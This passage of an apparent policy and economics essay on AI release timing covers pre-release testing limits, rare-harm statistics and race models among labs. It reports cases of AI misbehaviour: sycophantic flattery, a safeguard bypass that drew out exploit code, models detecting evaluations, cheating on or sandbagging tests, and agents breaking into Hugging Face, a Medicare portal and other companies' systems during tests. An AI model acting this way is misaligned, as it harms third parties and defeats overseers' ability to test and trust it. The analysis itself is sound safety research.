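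Online services are easier to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

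General use revealed within three days what the tests had missed. OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update had liked it. But the case only partly supports learning by release, because some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users' ratings were positive. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a test for it to its launch process. A laboratory test might well have found the problem, and OpenAI added one afterwards.

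The withdrawal was also unusually easy, because an earlier version was ready to take over and customers lost little. But it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, on 9 June. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) notes that the order covered even its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone in order to comply.

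The main evidence was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the advanced abilities that the safeguards were meant to block. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could check it.

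The government's reasons are less clear. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes an official who blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before the launch.

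Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

Thousands of hours of testing before launch had not produced a universal bypass of the safeguards, and the Amazon report did not contain one either. The release did lead to a narrower finding and a repair within three weeks. But the episode also shows a risk that the example left out, which is that a service a developer can switch off within hours can also go offline because of weak or disputed evidence. In the example, suspending a sound model for three weeks would lose 15 if customers never made up the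 lost use, twice the advantage of releasing first. A developer that plans to rely on withdrawal therefore needs to decide in advance which findings would justify it. After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses, based on what an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, how much effort it takes and how easily others could find it.

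### Limited release

A limited release lies between waiting and general release. If it goes to a random tenth of all customers, it is worth 70.75 in the example, a tenth of the way from waiting (70) to releasing first (77.5). Since benefits, harm and losses from delay all shrink in proportion, either waiting or general release is always at least as good as this kind of limited release.

A limited release becomes better than both waiting and a general release when the chosen users do less harm or get more benefit than others. Suppose the chance of a defect is 30 per cent. Waiting is then worth 50, and a general release with possible withdrawal is worth only 32.5. Releasing the model for five weeks to a tenth of the developer's customers, whose use does a third of the usual harm, is worth 51.25. The gain over waiting is small because the group is small, but the developer can also still choose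 a wider release (the option value of the previous section) and may learn something from use.

Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar arrangement for whole economies, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage may use the new technology freely, while the most dangerous sectors must wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox of this kind is better than leaving adoption to firms, because firms ignore part of the social damage and the most harmful sectors might otherwise adopt first.

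The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from beginning to end. Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it first to partners chosen for how they would use it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these partners used it to find weaknesses in their own software. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser using the model, about ten times as many as with Anthropic's previous model.

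OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers but limited its most advanced cyber functions, which would be the most dangerous if misused, to a group of testers. Customers could then reveal failures that occur in everyday use without having access to those functions. Governments have also asked for limited releases. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI received a request to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

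### Giving defenders a head start

The strongest argument for releases like Project Glasswing is that the first users can make later users safer. *The Oracle's Gambit* models this as a game in which a laboratory decides how long defenders of computer systems have a new model before attackers get it.

Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and distribute it, and users then take time to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a distributed patch. Each side can attempt one step a week, and a better model raises its chance of success. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the paper's estimates imply that attackers need about seven weeks on average to be ready to exploit a flaw, while defenders need about ten to distribute a patch. Attackers finish first because they have fewer steps. If attackers have only the older Claude Opus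 4.6, they need almost twelve weeks, and defenders finish first.

This is why the paper finds little benefit in giving better models to both sides at once. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defenders' total losses fall only from 13.79 to 13.22 (in units of one week's damage from an unpatched flaw). If defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers remain one generation behind, losses fall to 9.47 and the frequency of attacks is 0.26. Withholding the new model from everyone does not help either, because it leaves the two sides equal.

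The researchers tested this conclusion on four successive pairs of models. For each pair, they drew 150 sets of possible abilities from the range of their estimates and solved the game for each set. Giving defenders a head start was the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of sets. The share was highest for the pair of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, where the median head start was 12 weeks. With two flaws instead of one, the best head start for that pair was 24 weeks.

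These percentages measure how often the result survives uncertainty about the models' abilities, if the rest of the game is correct, not the probability that a head start is the right policy. The researchers estimated the abilities rather than measuring them, using a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates based on shared evidence. The five "experts" were roles played by a single language model, GPT-5.1, which converted test results and system cards into weekly chances of success. The five roles may well share the same errors, which the spread between their answers would not reveal.

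Some other inputs are better supported, such as the speed at which users install patches, which comes from an industry average of 63 days to fix a vulnerability. The cost of delay is much less certain. The researchers chose a value at which a head start of limited length was best in an artificial trial case. For the step to Mythos Preview, some head start remained best at every delay cost they tried, but its length varied. The specific lengths of 12 and 24 weeks are therefore much less well supported than the general advice to let defenders go first.

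The game also assumes that attackers cannot steal the new model or use a rival's equivalent during the head start. It covers at most three flaws and a single generation of models, and it assumes that defenders always know exactly how far the attackers have progressed. Most importantly for the timing of evidence, it assumes that the laboratory already knows what its model can do. The head start gives defenders time to use the model, and the game does not allow for anyone discovering that the model itself is defective.

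### What a small group cannot reveal

A developer may also use a limited release to look for such defects, but a small group of users will miss rare ones. If 1,000 people use a model and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, 1.5 million of 500 million users would be harmed. Similarly, in Gans's model, adoption by 1 per cent of users has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the harm.

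Releasing a model only to selected users also leaves other harms undiscovered, even if the group is large. Trusted partners are unlikely to attack anyone, so their use reveals little about what criminals will try. Security engineers looking for software flaws will rarely ask the model whether to leave a marriage or stop taking a medicine. Sometimes the selected users also have different safeguards from the public. The partners who had Mythos 5 worked with fewer safeguards than Fable 5's customers, so however long they used it, they would not have found a way around the protections their version lacked.

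A developer can also measure the wrong thing. The small group that tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update gave it good ratings. OpenAI admits that the trial lacked the right signals to show the problem. It tracked whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Collecting the same ratings from more users would probably have led to the same conclusion with greater confidence.

Other harms depend on how many people have the model. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but changes behaviour once it is widely used. Similarly, a trial may find that a hundred students with a new model do better than their classmates. However long it runs, that trial can't show whether teachers would change their exams and students would stop doing the reading if every school had the model.

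## Why some harms are discovered late

### Rare harms

Tests and small groups of customers can both miss a rare harm because they involve too few uses for it to appear. If a harm occurs independently in a fraction *r* of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* trials is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Testers need about 3/*r* trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses, that is about 3,000 trials, and for one that occurs once in a million, it is about 3 million.

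A developer that runs 10,000 tests on a model has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in a million uses. If customers then use the model 100 million times a day, the harm will occur about 100 times daily. Running ten times as many tests would have raised the chance of finding it before release to only about 10 per cent.

Cases of harm after release help the developer discover a problem only if somebody recognises them. A person who gets a wrong medicine dose from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong, or may not report it. If one case in 1,000 leads to a report that the developer can recognise, the first such report comes after about 1,000 cases on average. At 100 cases a day, that takes ten days on average, but there is a one in twenty chance that it takes more than 30.

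A smaller release delays the first report without reducing the number of cases that occur before it. If only 1 per cent of customers have the model, one case occurs each day, and the first report comes after about 1,000 cases on average, which takes almost three years. Better monitoring reduces both the delay and the number of cases. If the developer recognises one case in 100, it learns of the harm after about 100 cases, or one day into a full release.

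### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

The calculation above treats each test as a yes-or-no result. Researchers have recently found ways to get more information from each test by estimating how likely the model was to give a harmful answer, even when it didn't give one.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse the same request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave a single answer to each request, using its most likely words, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, 74 per cent had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per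 cent. Two of the models also swapped places in the safety ranking after 1,000 answers per request, which matters to developers that judge a new model by comparing its scores with an older model's.

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that complied more often. They then weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. In 500 attempts, the original would probably never give the answer, while the unsafe version would give it about 50 times. Each of those 50 counts as only one-thousandth of an occurrence, because the answer is 1,000 times less likely in the original, so the estimate is 0.05 occurrences in 500 attempts, or one in 10,000.

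This method matched the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, so external evaluators who can only use the model through an online service can't apply it. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. They also used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful, so that model's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

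Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of queries to estimate the risk from a much larger one. They measure how likely each query is to produce a harmful behaviour. The largest of these probabilities tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. For example, the riskiest of 100 queries might produce a harmful answer once in 10⁶ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. A developer could then expect harmful answers after a large release even if its tests had produced none.

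The researchers used sets of 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast how likely the riskiest of 90,000 such queries was to produce a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases, and in 72 per cent across all the models and sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a query with a forecast 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer might have a true chance anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

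The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A developer going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million daily uses would have to extrapolate by five. The method also depends on the test queries resembling what people will ask after release, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Testers can estimate how often a model flatters its users once somebody has thought of measuring flattery, but neither method can reveal a kind of harm that nobody has described.

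### A model of dangerous-capability tests

A model may be able to do something dangerous every time it tries, even though nobody has yet run a test that would show it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how long testers take to notice such abilities as AI systems improve.

In one model of safety testing, danger can increase along a single scale, and each test detects danger at a particular level. Each level has a detection rate, which is high if testers cover that level well. Testers estimate the danger as the highest level that any test has confirmed. The model has no false alarms, so this estimate is never above the true level.

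Let *y* be the system's true level of danger and *y*\* the danger threshold. If the detection rate *k* is the same at every level, the chance that testers know the system has crossed the threshold is 1 − exp(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*)). This chance is small just after the crossing, when few tests above the threshold apply, and grows as the system becomes more dangerous.

The paper uses two main measures of how well the tests work. The bias is the average estimate of the danger minus its true level. (The paper calls the bias positive, but by its own formula it is negative, since the testers underestimate the danger.) The lag is the average time between the crossing and its detection, in steps of AI progress, counting only crossings that testers eventually detect. The paper also calculates the chance that testers never detect the crossing.

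In the first example, danger rises from 0 to 10 in steps of 1, and the threshold is 5. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the lag from 1.5 steps to 0.5. Rates of 0.5 and 2 reproduce these figures. One step after danger crosses the threshold, testers have a 39 per cent chance of having noticed at the lower rate and an 86 per cent chance at the higher rate. As danger rises, their average underestimate approaches 2 units at the lower rate and half a unit at the higher one. Even at the lower rate, the chance of never noticing is just under 10 per cent, because the tests cover the whole scale evenly.

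Gaps in the tests are a bigger problem. Suppose nobody has built good tests for danger above level 6, so the detection rate there drops to 0.1. The chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 40 per cent for testers with the lower detection rate elsewhere, and is about 10 per cent for those with the higher rate. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, both groups miss the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time.

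The lag alone would be misleading. For testers with the lower rate, it falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when the tests above level 6 get worse, because many dangers that would have been found late are missed entirely and are not counted in the lag. A developer that recorded only the dangers it eventually found could conclude that its tests had improved.

Concentrating on the most severe dangers also delays discovery. If testers cover levels above 6 well and lower levels badly, they detect that the system has crossed the threshold about one step later than if they had covered all levels well, and they get little warning as it approaches. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a testing budget between the current level of danger and more severe levels. They add that starting late requires more investment in less time, partly because testers then know less about how fast the danger is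 growing.

Extra time helps in this model only if testers use it to build new tests, since an old test keeps giving the same result.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues expect some of their assumptions to fail in practice. They found it hard to infer real detection rates from published tests by METR and Apollo Research. Converting the lag into weeks also requires knowing how fast AI is improving. A lag of 1.5 steps is six months if each step takes four months, but about six weeks if each step takes one month.

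### When more testing time does not help

Testers most often miss an ability because they didn't try hard enough, or in the right way, to draw it out. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each of their harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models being tested. One request, a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated chance of less than one in a million of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. The most effective rewording had a 19 per cent chance. Testers who tried only the original wording would probably never have seen a harmful answer.

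More time helps if testers use it to look for better methods. With GPT-4, some concerning abilities were discovered only after two months. But extra time helps little if testers quickly reach a cap on their use of the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers have days instead of weeks, and that outside researchers often share a single capped connection to the model.

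Testers can also miss a harm because the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, testers need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm. If it recognises half of them, the harm appears in one run in 200, and they need about 600. If it recognises 99 per cent, they need about 30,000, and if it recognises all of them, no number of runs is enough. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, but a model may also recognise a test without showing it, so testers can't easily tell what share of tests a model recognises.

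Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more in tests. A model that copies the answers gets a high score that does not measure its ability. Models can also do badly on purpose, and testers may then miss a danger. Bova and colleagues cite Apollo Research experiments in which language models strategically underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. Because the score alone is misleading in both cases, somebody has to read records of what the model did, which takes longer when models work for hours on a single task.

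The tested version may also differ from the one people later use. An evaluator who receives a snapshot in April cannot find an ability the model acquires in May, even with three more months to study the April version. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an example. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company trained them when agents could already communicate with each other and reach the internet in ways it had not intended. A test of an earlier snapshot might have missed whatever they learned during that training.

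Tools can have the same effect after release. A model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it can run code and use a browser. The developer can repeat its tests whenever it adds a tool, but customers and other companies also build tools, often without telling the developer. In the cybersecurity tests described next, Anthropic did not know that its own models had internet access, and told them they had none.

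### Four incidents in 2026

METR warned in 2025 that a model can take harmful actions before it is released. In each of the four cases below, AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during work that their developers ran internally or commissioned, with no customer involved.

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates for the Hugging Face incident. The dates for the Australian Medicare statistics portal come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* covers the prime minister's public announcement. Anthropic gave its dates in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). For Google, the main sources are Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first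 known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer found out | Affected organisations told | Public learned of developer's role | From occurrence to discovery | From discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days from the start | 1 day |
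| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June (US time) | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | At most 55 days | At least 42 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 6 days |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | 8 to 13 weeks | About 7 weeks |

### Failures to look and failures to tell

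Anthropic discovered the incidents late almost entirely because it had not looked for them in its test records, where evidence of the earliest had been available for about three months. It began reviewing old records on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. Three days later, it informed its testing partner and began contacting the affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and its partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

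A reviewer who read only a small sample of the records would probably have missed the incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and only six were involved. Someone reading 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance. Automated monitoring can check every run, and some signs, such as an internet connection from a supposedly sealed test, are easy to search for.

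One of the three incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to trusted partners on 9 June. Anthropic's report does not date each incident separately. If this one came before the release, Anthropic decided to release the model without having read relevant evidence in its records. The evidence might not have changed the decision, since Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour.

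OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face but did not understand how serious they were. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call investigated and advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The responders shut the system down and made repairs, and the company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

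According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not know at the time how significant the communication between agents was. The detection that led the company to the attack came on 19 July, 22 days after the first alert. Bova and colleagues list a similar obstacle to effective testing: an organisation may dismiss early warnings as false alarms, especially when a deadline is close, in which case a short detection lag doesn't help. OpenAI doesn't say that a deadline influenced its staff, but it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

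OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected its models to the attack. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings the next day, before finishing its investigation. The attack was already public by then. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had detected and contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

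OpenAI discovered its agent's access to a Medicare portal only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, up to 55 days after the event. It then took at least another 29 days to inform Services Australia, which runs the portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as it had done with Hugging Face.

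The message also took time to reach people who could act on it. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. Staff saw the email on 11 September, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. In the meantime, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting such incidents and six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare case was not among them, probably because the framework sets a slower process for cases that affect third parties.

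Google's incident occurred in tests run by Irregular, whose tests were also involved in Anthropic's three incidents. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google made sure that the three affected companies knew, but the public learned of the incident only when the Wall Street Journal reported it on 18 September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. The model did stop in all three cases, but only after entering the companies' systems. Google apparently heard about this from Irregular about two months or more later, so its checks had not promptly alerted it to what the model had done.

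Public disclosure by one developer helped others discover their own incidents. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the fault in the tests before that review. Irregular then informed the other developers. OpenAI's wider review, which uncovered the Medicare access, also followed the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had waited 42 days to announce its role in that attack, the same time the public waited in the Medicare case, Anthropic might not have started looking until September.

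## How competition changes the decision to wait

Waiting usually costs a developer more when it has rivals. In the earlier example, where a release gains 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of a defect that costs 600, each week of waiting costs 4. Suppose each week also brings a 10 per cent chance that a rival launches first, which would force the developer to cut its prices and lose 60. Waiting then costs another 6 a week, or 10 in total. A perfect test still adds 50 to the expected value of the decision, but that now justifies a delay of only 5 weeks instead of 12.5. The test that catches 60 per cent of defects justifies 3 weeks instead of 7.5. A developer that bears only a quarter of the loss from a defect would wait up to half a week for the perfect test.

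When prices fall, customers gain what the developer loses, so the extra 6 is not a loss to society. Society still does best by waiting up to 12.5 weeks, so even a developer that bears the whole loss from a defect now waits too little.

Rivals also make it more attractive to release a model and keep testing it. If harm builds up evenly and the developer can withdraw the model, a weekly loss of 4 from waiting makes releasing first the better plan up to a 16 per cent chance of a defect. That limit rises to 40 per cent when competition raises the weekly loss to 10.

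In these figures, the rival's launch is a matter of chance. In reality, the rival faces the same decision and may launch early because it expects the developer to do so. Economists who have modelled such races disagree about whether greater danger slows the race down.

### A loss that both sides share

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost *I* and wins a prize worth *V*. The other player, the follower, gets a share *S* of the prize, and Tan expects *S* to be close to zero.

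The system is safe with probability π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.1 a month, the system is 63 per cent likely to be safe after 10 months, 90 per cent after 23 and 95 per cent after 30. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

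The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

For example, let *V* be 100, *I* 10, *S* zero and π 90 per cent. If *D* is 1,000, the leader loses 20 on average and the follower loses 100. Both would be better off if nobody deployed the system, but each does 80 better by leading than by following. If *D* is 10,000, the leader loses 920 and the follower 1,000, so the difference is still 80. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes in which players race despite an expected loss. A larger *D* widens this range because it raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile, but not the prize needed to make leading better than following.

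The first of Tan's two remedies is a liability that only the leader pays if the system fails. In the example, a liability of 800 would cost the leader 80 on average and remove its advantage. A liability of 2*D* would make the leader deploy only when the prize justified both players' expected losses. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, and expects liability to work best for severe but survivable failures. Tan describes the liability as a deposit that the leader forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not the system fails, but in the equations the leader loses it only after a failure. If the leader forfeited it either way, a deposit of 80 would be enough in the example.

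The second remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that redistributes the winner's profits. If the players split the prize equally, neither gains by going first. But a smaller share for the follower has surprisingly little effect. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the value at which players race rises from 11 to 22, still far below the 100 at stake. When *D* is 1,000, the follower would have to get almost 48 per cent for the players' choices to match what is best for both together.

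### When the loss does not cancel

The loss cancels only if it is equally likely no matter who deploys the system or when. Tan's follower assumes the rival will deploy at once, with the same 90 per cent chance of safety. Suppose instead the rival would need another seven months, by which time the chance of safety would be 95 per cent.

| Loss to each player if the system fails | Deploy now | Rival deploys now | Rival deploys in seven months |
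|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −20 | −100 | −50 |
| 10,000 | −920 | −1,000 | −500 |

Deploying now is still better than letting the rival win in seven months if the loss is 1,000, and the two choices are equally good at a loss of 1,600. At 10,000, waiting is much better, even for a player that is certain to lose the race. A large danger can therefore lead a player to wait if waiting delays the first deployment.

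The result also changes if one system is safer than the other. A player that believes its own system is 95 per cent safe and its rival's 90 per cent has an extra reason to go first, worth 5 per cent of *D*. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and notes that leaders of AI companies have used this argument to defend their own haste. Such a player hurries more as the danger grows. By the same formula, a player that believes its rival's system is safer has a reason to let the rival go first, which also grows with *D*. Tan discusses only players who think their own system is the safer one, a belief both sides can hold at once even though at most one of them can be right.

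Most harms from frontier models do not affect rival developers equally. If a chatbot gives wrong medicine doses, its users suffer and its developer may have to pay compensation, while a competitor may gain customers. Because the competitor does not share the developer's loss, the developer still has some reason to wait. The prize is also divided more evenly than Tan assumes, since customers buy from several developers at once. Tan's argument therefore fits a final race for AGI better than an ordinary product launch.

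### When rivals pause together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it in response to a call that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same month to slow frontier AI development.

In the model, each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full speed and can change speed at any time. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed rate, which is slower than full-speed development. Whenever the more capable firm is above the safe level, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms ignore any other harm the disaster would do.

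Suppose that a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits by 40 per cent a year and its rival's lowers them by 20 per cent. If both race, their profits grow by 20 per cent a year. If safety research advances at half of full speed and both firms keep pace with it, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year and there is no risk. Suppose also that the risk is the same however far capability exceeds the safe level. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three outcomes for firms that start level with each other and with safety:

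- If the risk is below 10 per cent a year, racing pays better than pacing even for the two firms together, and they can't sustain a slowdown.
- Between 10 and 20 per cent, both would earn more by pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Either outcome can last.
- Above 20 per cent, racing cannot last, because a firm with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

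A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, the opposite of Tan's result. The disaster hits both firms equally in both models, but in Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down reduces the risk immediately, and its rival may respond by slowing down too. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier. If it advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the limits would fall to 5 and 10 per cent.

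Firms find it harder to hold back once they are far beyond the safe level. Existing models remain dangerous during a pause, and the leading firm may decide that safety research would take too long to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always know where the safe level is. A developer whose tests are late could pass that level without noticing, and might be too far beyond it to gain from pausing by the time it found out.

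Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that hide their progress until they deploy a model. A firm can then race secretly and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example, if the risk is 11 per cent a year and firms discount future profits by 25 per cent a year, they hold back only if progress stays hidden for no more than about eight months. If the risk is 15 per cent, they hold back even when progress stays hidden for about four years. External evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten this period by reporting on unreleased models.

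*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, considers firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. If news about a rival's progress is very unreliable, both firms may race until disaster is certain. With good information, they always stop eventually, though each would prefer the other to stop first. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be irrational, both race until the disaster.

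### One scenario with three laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much a common limit on speed might achieve. In the paper, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. The period studied runs from the arrival of AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge grows over time, so a slower laboratory has more of it when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the future profits of all three.

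Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and 75 per cent risk in the first row come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Being first earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
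| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule requires every laboratory to spend the same share of its computing power on research, set at the level that maximises their joint profits. If only one laboratory follows the rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This fall is 27 per cent of the reduction achieved when all three follow it.

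The shared loss still affects each laboratory's decision, because each adds its own danger and can reduce the total by slowing down. But each counts only a third of the harm it adds, and finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule. About 0.075 of that 0.083 comes from the contest for the prize.

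The prize's large role follows mostly from one assumption. Gan set the reward for being early at the value that makes laboratories spend half of their computing power on research, so the model can't show independently that the prize is the main cause. Removing the contest closes more of the gap between racing and the common rule when the danger is greater. When full speed carries a 75 per cent risk, it closes 91 per cent of the gap if Gan removes the contest first, and 39 per cent if each laboratory already counts all the harm it adds. At a 25 per cent risk, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent.

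This scenario also assumes that waiting makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow, neither the racing laboratories nor the common rule would slow development, because taking longer would only prolong exposure to danger.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If such measures made every laboratory raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, and the laboratories responded by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Without that increase in capability research, the risk would fall further.

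### Knowing about rivals and knowing about dangers

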